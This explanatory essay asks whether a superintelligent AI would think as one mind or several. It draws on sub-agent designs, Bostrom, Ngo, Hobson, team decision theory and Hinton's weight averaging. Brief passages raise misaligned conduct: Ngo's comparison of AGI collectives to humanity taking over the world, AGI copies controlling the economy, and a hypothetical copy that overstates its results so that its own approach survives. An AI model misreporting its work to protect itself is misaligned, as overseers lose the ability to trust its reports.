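# Would a superintelligent AI need several separate minds?

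## What would make an AI system one mind or several

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system whose intellectual abilities far surpass those of the best human minds in nearly every field. It could be a single agent with one set of beliefs and plans, but it wouldn't have to be, because a program can run in many places at once. AI companies already sell products in which one running model assigns parts of a job to others and combines the results. So a superintelligent system facing a hard problem would have some choice about how to organise its thinking.

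One view is that a single mind is enough for a superintelligent AI, and that dividing it gains nothing. A second is that the AI would run a great many copies of itself, but the copies would be so alike that they amount to one mind. The third is that hard problems need minds that really differ, because they have learned different things or been trained differently.

In this debate, "mind" has a functional meaning. It refers to a system that forms beliefs from the information it holds and chooses actions based on those beliefs. This definition leaves open how many conscious subjects, if any, such a system would contain.

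Suppose a system has a month and a thousand processors to prove an open conjecture in mathematics. It could (a) use all the processors to run a single model that thinks in one long train of thought. It could (b) run a thousand copies of itself for an hour, each attempting the whole problem, and keep the best attempt. It could (c) run a thousand copies that each work for the whole month and keep their own notes. Or it could (d) put differently trained models on the problem. Most people would call (a) one mind and (d) several. The middle cases are harder to classify, and we can't say anything useful about them without knowing where a model's knowledge is stored.

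A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, has knowledge in two places. Its weights, the numbers set during training, hold its general knowledge, such as the standard theorems of number theory and the usual ways of proving them. Its context is the text and data available to one running instance at that moment, such as the statement of the conjecture, the lemma that failed this morning, or the error message from a proof checker. Copies are running instances with the same weights, so a thousand copies have the same general knowledge of mathematics but may have quite different contexts.

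A sub-agent is an instance that a larger system launches to do part of its work. It has its own context and some freedom to decide how to proceed. Many sub-agents are copies of the model that launched them, though they don't have to be. A module, by contrast, is a part of one mind, such as a layer of a neural network, that was trained together with the other parts and can't pursue a task alone.

### How a present-day system starts sub-agents

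Willison, a programmer who follows these tools, noted in March 2026 that coding agents now widely support sub-agents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a good place to start for the procedure. It describes a product for answering research questions.

A user's question goes first to a lead agent, which is a running model with access to search and other tools. The lead agent works out a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then creates sub-agents and writes each of them a brief. The engineers found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of the lead agent wrote briefs like "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that brief,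 one sub-agent researched the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

In Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, an ordinary sub-agent starts with instructions for its role, a brief from the lead agent, and usually the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the state of the code. It doesn't receive the user's conversation or the files that the lead agent has already read. If the lead agent omits a finding from the brief, the sub-agent has to rediscover it or work without it. Anthropic therefore advises developers to include file paths, error messages and earlier decisions in the brief.

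By default, the sub-agent runs on the same model as its parent, but a developer can assign it a cheaper one. It searches, reads and runs commands in its own context, and it can start further sub-agents, up to three layers down. Up to twenty can run at once unless the user changes the limit. For larger jobs, the model writes a script that can coordinate hundreds of agents from outside the conversation.

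When a sub-agent finishes, the lead agent receives only its final message, not its dead ends or the forty web pages it read. The lead agent reads these messages, decides whether to send out more sub-agents, and writes the answer. In the 2025 system, the lead agent had to wait for each batch to finish before doing anything else, but in Claude Code sub-agents now run in the background by default. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes much the same pattern in Codex, a rival programming tool, which starts specialised agents in parallel and collects their results into one response.

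Logs and exploratory notes are kept out of the main conversation because, OpenAI warns, a context full of them makes a model less reliable over a long session. But the brief sent to another instance and the report that comes back both leave things out. Handoff loss is the reliability a system loses when one instance passes its work to another in a summary.

Unlike a fresh sub-agent, a fork starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far, so it has everything its parent had in context. It then continues separately. Claude Code can fork a conversation, and Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes a similar arrangement for another developer's tool. Forking is easy because it only requires copying. Merging, which means bringing what the forks learned back into one instance, is much cruder at present. A fork in Claude Code returns only its final result, just as a fresh sub-agent does.

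Cases (b) and (c) are therefore less exotic than they may sound. Copies that begin with the same question don't produce the same work, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Anthropic's engineers point out that agents vary from run to run even with identical prompts, so one might search three sources and another ten. As for (c), a developer can already give a sub-agent a folder of notes that lasts from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes runs of hours or days in which some agents approach a problem from independent angles and others try to refute what they found, until the answers converge. A month spent on a conjecture would be a longer run of the same general kind.

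### Bostrom's three forms and Ngo's collectives

In the best-known classification, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. As *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises them, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all, much as humans can do intellectual work that other animals can't. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. According to *Collective superintelligence*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, Bostrom requires the whole to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, so a large company or the scientific community doesn't qualify.

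The three forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. Collectives do best when a job breaks into parts that can proceed in parallel, and adding members or organising them better can improve a collective. Dividing the work doesn't help much with a task like finding a fact on the internet. The reading group's guide notes that someone working at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. Bostrom called these differences in direct reach. He thought the three forms had the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others.

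In the conjecture example, (a) relies on speed, while (b), (c) and (d) are collectives. Quality matters in all four, since any of them would go better if the underlying model had better mathematical ideas. Bostrom's forms therefore describe what a system is good at, but leave it fairly open how many minds are at work. A very fast single system could spend one day on algebraic methods and the next on analytic ones, and an outside observer might find it hard to distinguish from a small team.

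Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, came closer to the question of how many minds an AI system would have in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. Ngo started from the idea that people would have strong reasons to copy an AGI as soon as they had one, since copies do more useful work, and to let the copies share what they discover. He compared the result to humanity as chimpanzees might see it, because no single human was clever enough to take over the world, and doing so took millions of people and a long cultural evolution.

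Ngo distinguished three arrangements that are easily confused. The first is a single AGI made of modules and trained end to end, meaning that one training process adjusts all the parts at once towards one objective. The second is Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a web of interlinked AI systems that complete tasks together, each trained for its own kind of task. For the conjecture, these services might include one system that searches the literature, another that turns informal arguments into formal ones, and a proof checker. The third, which is the one that interested Ngo, is a collective AGI, whose members work together somewhat as people do. It would be more like a department of a thousand all-round mathematicians.

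The members of a collective differ from the modules of a single system in four ways. Training acts on each member's own behaviour, and members cooperate because it benefits them individually, whereas modules are trained centrally on one objective. The members are fairly alike and may start out identical. Each is generally intelligent, so it can change roles. Each might also have large-scale goals of its own, which is why Ngo then compared the safety of collectives with that of single systems.

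Today's sub-agents don't fit neatly into this scheme. A sub-agent that reviews code looks like one of Drexler's services, because it has a narrow job and perhaps only a few tools. But its narrowness comes from its context. It runs on a general model that could write the code instead if given a different brief, which makes it closer to Ngo's collective. Ngo's point about training is less secure, since a developer could score a whole team of copies on its joint result and adjust their shared weights accordingly. Ngo noted that it's hard to work out which member deserves the credit in such training, but that doesn't rule it out. The resulting team would have some features of both modules and colleagues.

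### Hobson's grades and tests

In a reply to *AGIs as collectives*, Donald Hobson doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and a population of AIs. Some possible systems are clearly one or the other, but many seemed to him to fall in between, just as some icy bodies in the solar system can't be clearly classed as planets or something else until somebody picks a criterion.

His example was iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed training scheme. A model learns to imitate the answers a person gives with the help of many copies of an earlier model, and the cycle then repeats. The product may be a single neural network, but if the imitation were perfect, it would reproduce the work of an exponentially large number of people consulting one another. One can call that network a single agent or a population, and its architecture alone doesn't settle which.

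To show how finely relatedness can vary, Hobson considered agents that each consist of a neural network and a memory, the memory being just a block of numbers. At every step the memory and a new observation go into the network, and an updated memory and an action come out. Since anyone can duplicate such an agent at any moment, its history branches like a family tree. Two momentary states of such agents can then stand in any of nine relations:

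1. They are bitwise identical, the same down to the last digit.
2. One is the successor of the other: the network is the same, and the later memory came from running the earlier one on some observation.
3. Their memories have a common ancestor.
4. They have the same network and no memory in common.
5. One network came from the other by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights in training.
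6. Both networks came by gradient descent from a common ancestor.
7. They have the same architecture and training environment, but training began from different random values.
8. They have the same architecture and different training.
9. They have different architectures, for example in the number or size of their layers.

In a language model, the weights correspond to the network and the context to the memory. A fork and its parent are therefore at grade 3 once they have diverged. An ordinary sub-agent running on its parent's model is close to grade 4, but not quite there, because its brief summarizes what the parent knew. The list orders agents by descent, not by how much they now disagree. Two copies at grade 3 could have very different opinions about the conjecture after a month, while two models at grade 7 might give the same answer to nearly every question.

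Hobson also proposed two ways to make the boundary clearer. The first is to ask whether there are several AIs with different final goals, whose interactions can reasonably be modelled with game theory. The telltale sign would be one piece of code that models another and randomises its own action to stop the other from predicting it. The second is to cut all the cables between two sets of computers, so that no information can pass, and see whether both sides still show optimisation behaviour, meaning that each still pursues some end.

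| Case | Grade of relatedness | Do the parts play against each other? | Do both sides still pursue ends after the cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One long train of thought | 2, from one moment to the next | No | No, if the model spans all the processors |
| (b) A thousand copies for an hour | 1 at the start, 3 soon after | No | Yes, for the rest of the hour |
| (c) A thousand copies for a month, with their own notes | 3, or 6 if the copies also retrain | Not at the start | Yes, for the rest of the month |
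| (d) Differently trained models | 5 to 9 | It depends on their goals | Yes |

Case (a) is a very clear example of one mind because each processor does part of the arithmetic for every word, so neither half of the machines can write the next line of the proof without the other.

The two tests give different answers for the thousand copies in (b). The copies have no reason to outwit one another, but each would keep working if it were cut off from the rest, so by the scissors test alone they are a thousand agents. That number seems too high. If the copies also used the same random numbers, they would all write the same attempted proof word for word. Each would still pass the scissors test, but 999 of them would contribute nothing.

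Case (c) begins without conflict but might not stay that way. Suppose that halfway through the month the system starts moving processors to the copies with the most promising reports. If a copy cares whether its own approach survives, it now has a reason to overstate its results, and the others have a reason to discount them. That would be a game in Hobson's sense. An agent assigned to refute another agent's proof is not in such a game, even though the two look like opponents, because they serve the same final goal and neither gains by being unpredictable to the other.

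Different training, as in (d), makes different goals more likely but does not guarantee them. For example, models from two rival companies might both aim only to prove the conjecture.

### Three senses of "separate"

"Separate" can mean at least three things. Two processes have separate computation if each can run without the other. They have separate information if one has received information that the other hasn't, which is called its private evidence. They have separate aims if they would rank possible outcomes differently.

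Separate computation, separate information and separate aims don't always occur together. A thousand copies of an AI that write the same proof word for word run separate computations but have the same information and aims. Two mathematicians who collaborate by letter have separate information but share an aim. Two chess players see the same board, so they have the same information about the position, but they want opposite results.

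The scissors test detects separate computation and the game-theoretic test detects separate aims, but neither detects separate information. That is why (b) and (c) look so alike in the last two columns of the table, although they differ greatly in practice. After an hour, a copy in (b) has little information that another copy couldn't work out in the next hour. A copy in (c) that has spent three weeks on one approach has learned where it fails, which published lemmas are less general than they look, and which variant might still be worth trying. None of that is in the weights it shares with the other 999. If a mind is a system that forms beliefs from the information it holds, then these copies have begun to form different beliefs, even though they had the same training and are working on the same proof. How long they stay different depends largely on how much of what it has learned each copy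 can pass on to the rest, and how easily.

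## The case that one mind is enough

Large human projects take many people, mostly because of limits in the human body and brain. A superintelligence might not have the same limits, so a large AI project might not need many minds.

### Why people need teams

A person can keep only a handful of new items in mind at once. Nobody can think about every part of an airliner together, so the manufacturer gives the wings to one group and the landing gear to another, then employs more people to make sure the parts fit. A present-day language model can have several hundred pages in its context, and a future system could have far more. Larger contexts raise the limit but don't remove it, because every machine has a finite memory, and today's models become less reliable as their contexts fill up.

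People also exchange knowledge slowly. A surgeon can't quickly teach a lawyer what she learned in twenty years of operating, so a lawyer with a case about surgery hires the surgeon as an expert witness. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo noted that human language carries much less than human thought, and that AI systems could send each other data at an arbitrarily high rate. But a system that can transfer knowledge this easily can also gather all of it in one mind.

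People also divide labour because lives are short and training is long. A cardiologist trains for more than ten years and would need much of another career to become a structural engineer as well. A language model learns cardiology and engineering in the same training run, and it doesn't age. A specialist model might still beat a generalist of the same size in the specialist's field, so this reason for dividing labour could still apply in a weaker form.

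Many human groups exist because people want different things. Divorcing spouses each hire a lawyer, and a legislature has several parties because the voters disagree. An AI system with one aim has no opposing sides to represent unless it creates them.

The last reason is about location, not the brain. A person can't inspect a bridge in Lagos and a dam in Lima on the same morning. An AI system could have cameras at both, although signals take time to travel between the two sites. It would then need either one decision-maker that receives both pictures or a separate one for each camera.

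### Teams with one goal

Team decision theory, which began in economics, deals with agents that share a goal but have different information. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) added explicit messages to it. At every step in the model, each member of the team receives an observation, can send a message, and then acts. The members' combined actions change the world, and the whole team gets a single reward. The members are selfless, meaning that each ranks outcomes exactly as the team does. Every message arrives instantly and without errors, and communication is called free when sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward.

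Suppose two robots have to push a crate out of a room with a left door and a right door. Each door is open with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The first robot can see only the left door, and the second only the right. The crate moves only if both robots push the same way, and they have one try. A single agent with both robots' cameras and arms would fail only when both doors were shut, so it would succeed with probability 3/4.

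Two robots that can't communicate succeed at most half the time. They could agree beforehand always to push left, which works whenever the left door is open. Or each could push towards its own door if that door is open, and towards the other door if it isn't. This second rule works when exactly one door is open, but fails when both are, because the robots then push in opposite directions.

If the robots can exchange messages without restriction, each can report what it sees. Both then know the state of both doors and can follow the same plan as the single agent, so they also succeed three times in four. In this example, even one message is enough. The first robot sends "left" if its door is open and "right" if it isn't, and both push that way.

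Pynadath and Tambe prove that, under free communication, a team whose members tell each other everything they observe never does worse than a team with any other communication policy. A team that shares everything can imitate one that does well by keeping quiet at certain moments, or even by lying. Each member knows all the observations, so it can work out what its counterpart in the other team would have known and do what that counterpart would have done. The team therefore faces the same problem as a single agent that has all the sensors and controls all the actuators (the arms, motors and other devices that carry out actions).

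Without communication, even finding the best plan becomes much harder. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) shows how much harder. A Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step in a world whose next state depends on the present state, the agent's action and chance. For a single agent that sees only part of the state, finding the best plan over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means the task is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.

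For two or more agents with separate observations, the task is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Any algorithm that does will most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case. If n is 10, 2^n is 1,024, while 2^(2^n) has 309 digits.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor, with rules about which tiles can lie next to each other and which tile goes in the corner. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile without knowing the other's square. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match, and if the squares are neighbours, the tiles must be compatible. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed in advance on the same correct tiling of the whole floor. A floor about a million squares wide can be specified with only twenty binary digits, but its tiling covers about a trillion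 squares. An agent that saw both squares would only need to find two tiles that satisfy the rules for that pair.

Pynadath and Tambe show that the harder class also applies when the agents can send messages but each message reduces their reward. If messages don't reduce the reward, the problem is only as hard as it is for a single agent. Messages make no difference to the difficulty if each agent can already see the whole state.

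However, complexity measures how hard it is to plan, not how well the team then performs. Pynadath and Tambe point out that cutting off all the agents' sensors would make planning easier, though one would expect the team to do worse. Their theorem also means that a team with free communication does as well as a single agent, so it is no reason to avoid teams. It gives the one-mind view more modest support, because separate decision-makers with a common goal add nothing when they can share information freely and can do worse when they can't.

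### What messages leave out

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to systems built from language models. It treats a group of planners, workers and reviewers as a network in which messages travel forward until a last stage gives the answer. All the stages may share some outside information, such as the user's request, and a single stage may obtain more, for example by searching a database. Everything else in the network is either chance or a message derived from that information.

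Their first result is that the network can't do better on average than a central Bayesian decision maker. This ideal reasoner has all the outside information, assigns the correct probabilities given that information, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The network's answer depends on the truth only through the outside information, so the central reasoner could always reproduce that answer, or choose a better one if there is one. This holds even if the stages have private information, provided that the central reasoner receives it too.

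A second theorem gives the size of the gap. Let Y be the right answer, H the information available to the centre, and M the messages that reach the last stage. Suppose the last stage has to state a probability for each possible answer. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one, so a confident correct forecast costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. On average, with the best possible forecasts in both cases:

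loss using M − loss using H = I(Y; H | M)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much more someone who had read the messages would learn about the answer by seeing the original information.

Suppose a program has a bug in one of four files, each equally likely, and an error log identifies the file. An agent that reads the log gives probability 1 to the right file, so its loss is 0. If a sub-agent instead reads the log and reports only whether the bug is in the two user interface files or the two database files, the lead agent can do no better than give probability 1/2 to each of two files. Its loss is then −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit. This equals the information about the file that the lead agent could still get from the log after reading the report, so I(Y; H | M) = 1.

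If the report then goes through another agent, which passes on only that there is a bug, the final reader assigns a probability of 1/4 to each file and has a loss of 2 bits. Ao and colleagues show that under log loss, the losses along such a chain add up, here as 1 bit + 1 bit. A one-word message naming the file would have lost nothing, even if the log ran to forty pages, so neither the length of a message nor the number of stages matters in itself.

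But a sender often can't know which details matter. A commenter in an online discussion of single and multiple agents imagined Sherlock Holmes investigating a crime at a hotel where none of the workers had seen anything very odd. Holmes gets a clear picture of the crime by interviewing all of them. If each worker had instead sent him a summary of anything important, he might have received only blank pages.

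Ao and colleagues illustrated their theorems with 200 four-choice exam questions. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, got 90.7% right on its own. When they divided the work into stages, each of which saw only the previous stage's message, accuracy fell to 41.2% with two stages, 43.5% with three, and 22.5%, no better than guessing, with five. With three stages, the accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 89.9% to 37.0%.

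This design is harsher than that of an ordinary product, where the lead agent still has the user's question when the reports come back. In the three-stage version, the first agent was told to analyse the question without answering it, and the later agents never saw the original question. The figures show how much damage poor messages can do, but they don't estimate how much a normal system loses in handoffs. The format of the messages also mattered. In a comparison on 50 questions, three stages reached 75.2% when they passed along a probability for each option, against 58.1% when they wrote prose.

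New information had a different effect from new stages. On questions about 200 invented entities, the same model, working as a single agent both times, scored 24.3% without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one. On the exam questions, where it already knew most of the material, access to Wikipedia didn't raise its score. Ao and colleagues therefore warn that when a team gets more searches or documents than the single agent it is compared with, a better score may come from the extra information and not from the division of work.

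### Better minds and more minds

The theorems compare a mind with a team that has the same information, and they don't depend on how clever the members are. Ngo makes a different argument for one mind, based on quality, in *AGIs as collectives*. He claims that doubling the size of one person's brain would add far more intelligence than giving that person a collaborator, because end-to-end optimisation is efficient. The parts of one brain developed to work with each other, while two people have to rely on conversation.

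The commenter who imagined the hotel put it more bluntly. One human proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but a barn full of chickens could not, even though they have more brain in total, and adding more chickens would not help.

Nobody has tested Ngo's claim, and brain size alone can't be what matters, since elephants have larger brains than people. He presumably means a brain that grew and learned as a whole at the larger size. The chicken example is better evidence, but for the narrower claim that some tasks need a minimum quality of mind and that adding more minds below that minimum doesn't help. This limit may not apply to copies of a superintelligence, since any one of them might be able to prove the theorem. Andrew Wiles, who proved it, didn't work entirely alone either. He built on results by several other mathematicians and repaired a gap in his first version with Richard Taylor's help.

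Ngo's comparison applies best to a developer deciding whether to train one large model or several small ones. A system given a month and a thousand processors to work on an open conjecture is already trained. It can't double the size of its network without a great deal of retraining, but it can start another copy of itself right away. Ngo saw some advantage in this kind of flexibility, noting that people find it much easier to improve how they coordinate than how their brains work.

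### A centre without limits

The main objection to the formal argument is that it assumes a central decision maker with unlimited capacity. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) raises this objection to Ao and colleagues' theorems, and notes that a similar argument by Tran and Kiela assumes perfect use of the context. Such results hold for an agent whose accuracy doesn't fall as its context grows. A real model's accuracy can fall, so using a sub-agent with a fresh context could be worth the information lost in the handoff.

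The objection is more fundamental in pure mathematics. An ideal Bayesian reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The axioms and the statement of the conjecture are all the information it needs, so if a proof exists, it has the proof at once, without needing more time or processors. Applied to the conjecture, the theorem means that no team can beat a mathematician who already knows the answer. A real system has the same axioms but lacks the computation to work out everything that follows from them. Ao and colleagues observe that reasoning models can improve by spending more computation on the same evidence, but their theorems don't measure that gain.

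The free-communication result has the same gap. If ten robots have four possible moves each, the single agent that replaces them has to choose among 4^10 (1,048,576) joint moves at every step. Pynadath and Tambe warn that even the cases they consider easiest may involve an impractical number of states.

One can accept all this and still hold that more computation doesn't require more minds. In case (a), the single train of thought already runs on many processors, and none of them has its own beliefs about the conjecture. The commenter with the chickens made a similar point about a program spread over millions of computers, with its important data on several hard drives. If half the machines switch off, the program runs more slowly but is still one agent, so a system doesn't need separate minds to survive broken hardware either. A chess program can search different lines of play on different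 processors and record the results in a common table, then use them to reach one evaluation of the position and play one move.

This reply works as long as the parts can share what they find almost immediately. In some kinds of thinking, though, the parts can't do enough of the work in parallel. A language model normally writes each word based on the ones before it, so a thousand processors won't make a single train of thought a thousand times faster. Past some point, extra processors are useful only if they try something else, such as another approach to the proof. The different approaches could still belong to one mind if every result went straight into a shared record. But an approach that runs for three weeks with its own notes and sends back one page at the end is a separate mind in the functional sense, like the copies in case (c).

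The claim that one mind is enough has content only if it means that a superintelligence could keep its parts in communication using almost no time or computation, even on its hardest problems. If any well-coordinated group counted as one mind, the claim would be true whatever the system did. Fast cables wouldn't be enough, because each part also has to read what the others send. If each of a thousand parts writes a page an hour and all of them read everything, each has 999 pages an hour to read, which uses up the computation that the extra processors were supposed to provide. Pynadath and Tambe mention this "cognitive burden" as a possible addition to their model. In the version they analysed, taking in a message takes almost no time, however many teammates are sending them.

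## The case for many copies that amount to one mind

Copies of the same model might be able to share what they learn by adjusting their weights together, without reading each other's work. Supporters of the middle view therefore expect a superintelligence to run a great many copies of itself. They think the number would hardly matter, because the copies would know and want the same things.

Copies are attractive because they are cheap. A hospital that wants a second brain surgeon has to find someone who has already trained for more than a decade, while an AI company with one excellent programming model needs only more processors to have ten thousand of them the same day. Training the model may have taken months, but the company only has to do it once, however many copies it runs.

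### Bostrom's copy clans

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed goal coordination among the advantages that digital minds would have over brains. Large human groups waste effort because their members never want exactly the same thing. A "copy clan", his name for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid that waste.

Another advantage was that digital minds could acquire memories and skills by swapping files, whereas people need years of teaching. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. He added that the copies would need a standard format for their knowledge, which the first brain emulations (software models of particular human brains) wouldn't have.

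The copies in a clan with both advantages would share all their aims and almost all their information, and only their computation would be separate. In the functional sense of "mind", it would then be natural to call the clan one mind running in a billion places.

However, identical programs don't automatically have a common goal. If each copy's goal is for a certain company to survive, the copies share a goal, but if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, their goals conflict when only one processor is left.

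The shared database doesn't remove the burden of reading, either. A copy could look up anything the others had found, but only if it had a reason to look.

### Hinton's argument from averaging

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and a pioneer of neural networks, has an answer to the reading problem. Digital copies of one model can study thousands of different datasets and share the results by averaging. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts digital computers with analogue hardware that learns by exploiting its own physical quirks, much as a brain does. When such hardware fails, its knowledge is lost unless another machine has learned to mimic its outputs, which is slow.

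He described the procedure more fully in a June 2026 interview, which CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* transcribes. Each copy sees different data and works out how it would like to change its weights to absorb them. The copies then all change their weights by the average of what each one proposed. If they start with weights w, and copy number i proposes a change Δᵢ, the new weights of all N copies are:

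w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Suppose a weight is 0.50, and three copies calculate changes to it of +0.03, +0.02 and −0.02. The average is +0.01, so the weight becomes 0.51 in all three. The copies are identical again and can repeat the procedure with new data.

Averaging the copies' proposals works well when each proposal is one small step of ordinary training. If the copies have processed equal amounts of data, the average of their steps is the step a single copy would have taken after processing all the data together. Developers rely on this when they train one model across thousands of processors. The equivalence is no longer exact if the copies take many steps alone before averaging, and merging models that have trained separately is harder.

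Copies of a chatbot that are already talking to users don't share what they learn in this way. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a commentary in OhmyNews, objects that Hinton's wording gives the public the wrong impression. Today's language models do nearly all their learning before release. A chatbot only seems to learn during a conversation because the system stores earlier exchanges and puts them back into its context.

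The commentator also asks what happens when training on one server's data would lower a weight and training on another's would raise it. Averaging always gives a result, as it did for the third copy above, but the two changes may largely cancel. Averaging also shrinks a change to a thousandth of its size if only one copy in a thousand has encountered the lesson behind it. Developers can compensate by taking larger steps, at the risk of making training unstable. So Hinton's argument is strongest for things that many copies keep encountering, such as a common type of programming error, and weaker for something that one copy saw once.

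### A company of copies

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Wei Dai, 2019) applied the idea of shared goals to companies. Large companies have many advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, so companies tend to stop growing at some size. Much of this cost arises because employees and owners want different things. A sales manager may exaggerate a forecast to get a bigger budget, so head office pays auditors to check it, and honest managers spend time proving their honesty.

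If all the workers were AGIs that faithfully tried to do what the chief executive intended, nobody would exaggerate the forecast. Dai thought this would eliminate almost all internal coordination costs. As far as output was concerned, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control the entire economy. He found it plausible that some countries would nationalise everything and hand it to one AGI to outcompete the others.

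"Almost all" seems too strong, because Dai's argument covers only the costs from differences in values, and some costs come from differences in information. The two crate-pushing robots had exactly the same goal, yet they did worse than a single agent when they couldn't exchange messages. Similarly, a completely loyal sales manager may still not know that the factory is about to close for repairs.

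Ngo gave another reason for doubt in the comments on *AGIs as collectives*. He expected AGIs to vary so much in intelligence that changes in coordination costs wouldn't matter much. Differences in intelligence already have a huge effect among people, and he presumed that they would be much larger among AGIs. A company that wastes a third of its effort on internal disputes could beat one whose copies never quarrel, if its AGIs can design a better battery and the other company's can't.

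Ngo's answer weakens Dai's forecast about who would win more than it weakens the idea that copies of one AGI form one mind. It also depends on the competing companies having different models. If both can buy the same one, their workers are equally intelligent and coordination could decide which company wins. Ngo also had political doubts, because a country would need to know that the AGI was aligned before handing over its resources, and anyone whom every copy obeyed would be a dictator.

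The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel described such a company in more detail in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), though he was only 25% sure he was roughly right. He imagined an AI version of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Copies of it could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and conduct every negotiation. The copies would all work for the same bottom line, so Google's work could be much more like the product of a single mind.

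A central "mega-Sundar" would keep sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learned. The company would make these copies by distillation, which means training one model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the behaviour of another, so they wouldn't be exact copies. Patel expected them to share most factual knowledge, because facts take up little of a model's capacity, but to specialise in complex skills, which he thought would take up more. This design already goes partway towards the view that hard problems need minds that differ.

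Patel didn't think that one firm would necessarily absorb the whole economy, because it would still need outside profits and losses to correct its internal plans. A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Podcast doubted the value of even large teams. The reader argued that, with a fixed budget, splitting a project between two agents leaves each with half the computation, some of which they must use to exchange messages, so a firm that isn't in a hurry would do better with one agent. According to another comment in the exchange, coordination would add negligible overhead if the AIs were aligned, and there would eventually be enough computing power for billions of them.

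### What copies can send each other

All of these proposals depend on how much one copy can pass to another. The simplest channel is a message in ordinary language. According to *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, a set of lecture notes, a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits. A model that picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in theory put log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, into every token. Ordinary sentences carry much less per token because readers can predict much of what comes next. Still, 100 bits can be very useful if a colleague learns from them which lemma is false. Any model can read the message, even one with different weights.

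The sender of a message has to decide what the receiver needs. A shared file or memory store partly avoids this problem. A copy can save the whole record of a failed proof, and another copy can search it three weeks later for a detail that seemed unimportant at the time. The store can be as large as the disks allow, but a copy can use only the parts it finds and can fit into its context.

A system can also pass on a whole context, as it does when it forks an instance. This avoids handoff loss. At a maximum of 16.6 bits per token, a context of 200,000 tokens holds at most about 3.3 million bits. If the system also copies the internal numbers the model has computed from the text, a copy with the same weights doesn't have to process the text again.

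But forking only distributes the information in one instance's context. If two instances have each filled a 200,000-token context, a third with the same limit can't hold both contexts in full.

Patel hoped that copies would communicate directly through such internal numbers, which he called latent representations, with almost no misunderstanding. In a footnote, he also mentioned a reason to keep using words or other discrete symbols: having to fit a thought into a few symbols may force the sender to work out what is important.

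Averaging weight updates has by far the largest capacity. Hinton's estimate for a model with a trillion connections is about a trillion bits per exchange, or roughly one bit for each connection. Compared with a sentence, that is:

10¹² bits ÷ 10² bits = 10¹⁰

One update is therefore as large as ten billion sentences. A person who spoke a sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need nearly 1,600 years to say them all. A cable that carries 400 billion bits a second could send the update in 2.5 seconds. If the system used 16 bits for each connection, sending the update would take 40 seconds.

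| Channel | Size of one exchange | Size relative to a sentence | What the receiver has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message | About 100 bits per sentence | 1 | Read it |
| A shared store | No fixed limit | Depends on what the receiver retrieves | Find the right entry and read it |
| A whole context | Up to 3.3 million bits for 200,000 tokens | Up to 33,000 | Load it, or process the text again |
| A weight update | About a trillion bits for a trillion connections | 10 billion | Change its weights |

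The comparison with speech is a little misleading, because a trillion bits is the size of the update, not the amount a copy has learned. A copy computes its proposed update from its data and from weights that all the copies already have, so the update can't contain more information about the world than those data do. Suppose the copy has studied a 400-page book with 2,000 characters per page. At 8 bits per character, the book takes up 6.4 million bits, so the update is about 156,000 times larger. Sending the book would have given the other copies at least as much information.

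But then every copy would have to study the book. If a thousand copies shared a thousand books this way, they would have to study a book a million times in total. If each copy studied one book and they averaged their updates, they would have to do so only a thousand times. So weight sharing mainly saves the work of learning.

Sharing weights is somewhat less precise than sharing files. A small change to the weights may make a model slightly better at a whole field without letting it recall the wording of a particular page, which a file would preserve exactly. A system that shared its weights would probably still keep files.

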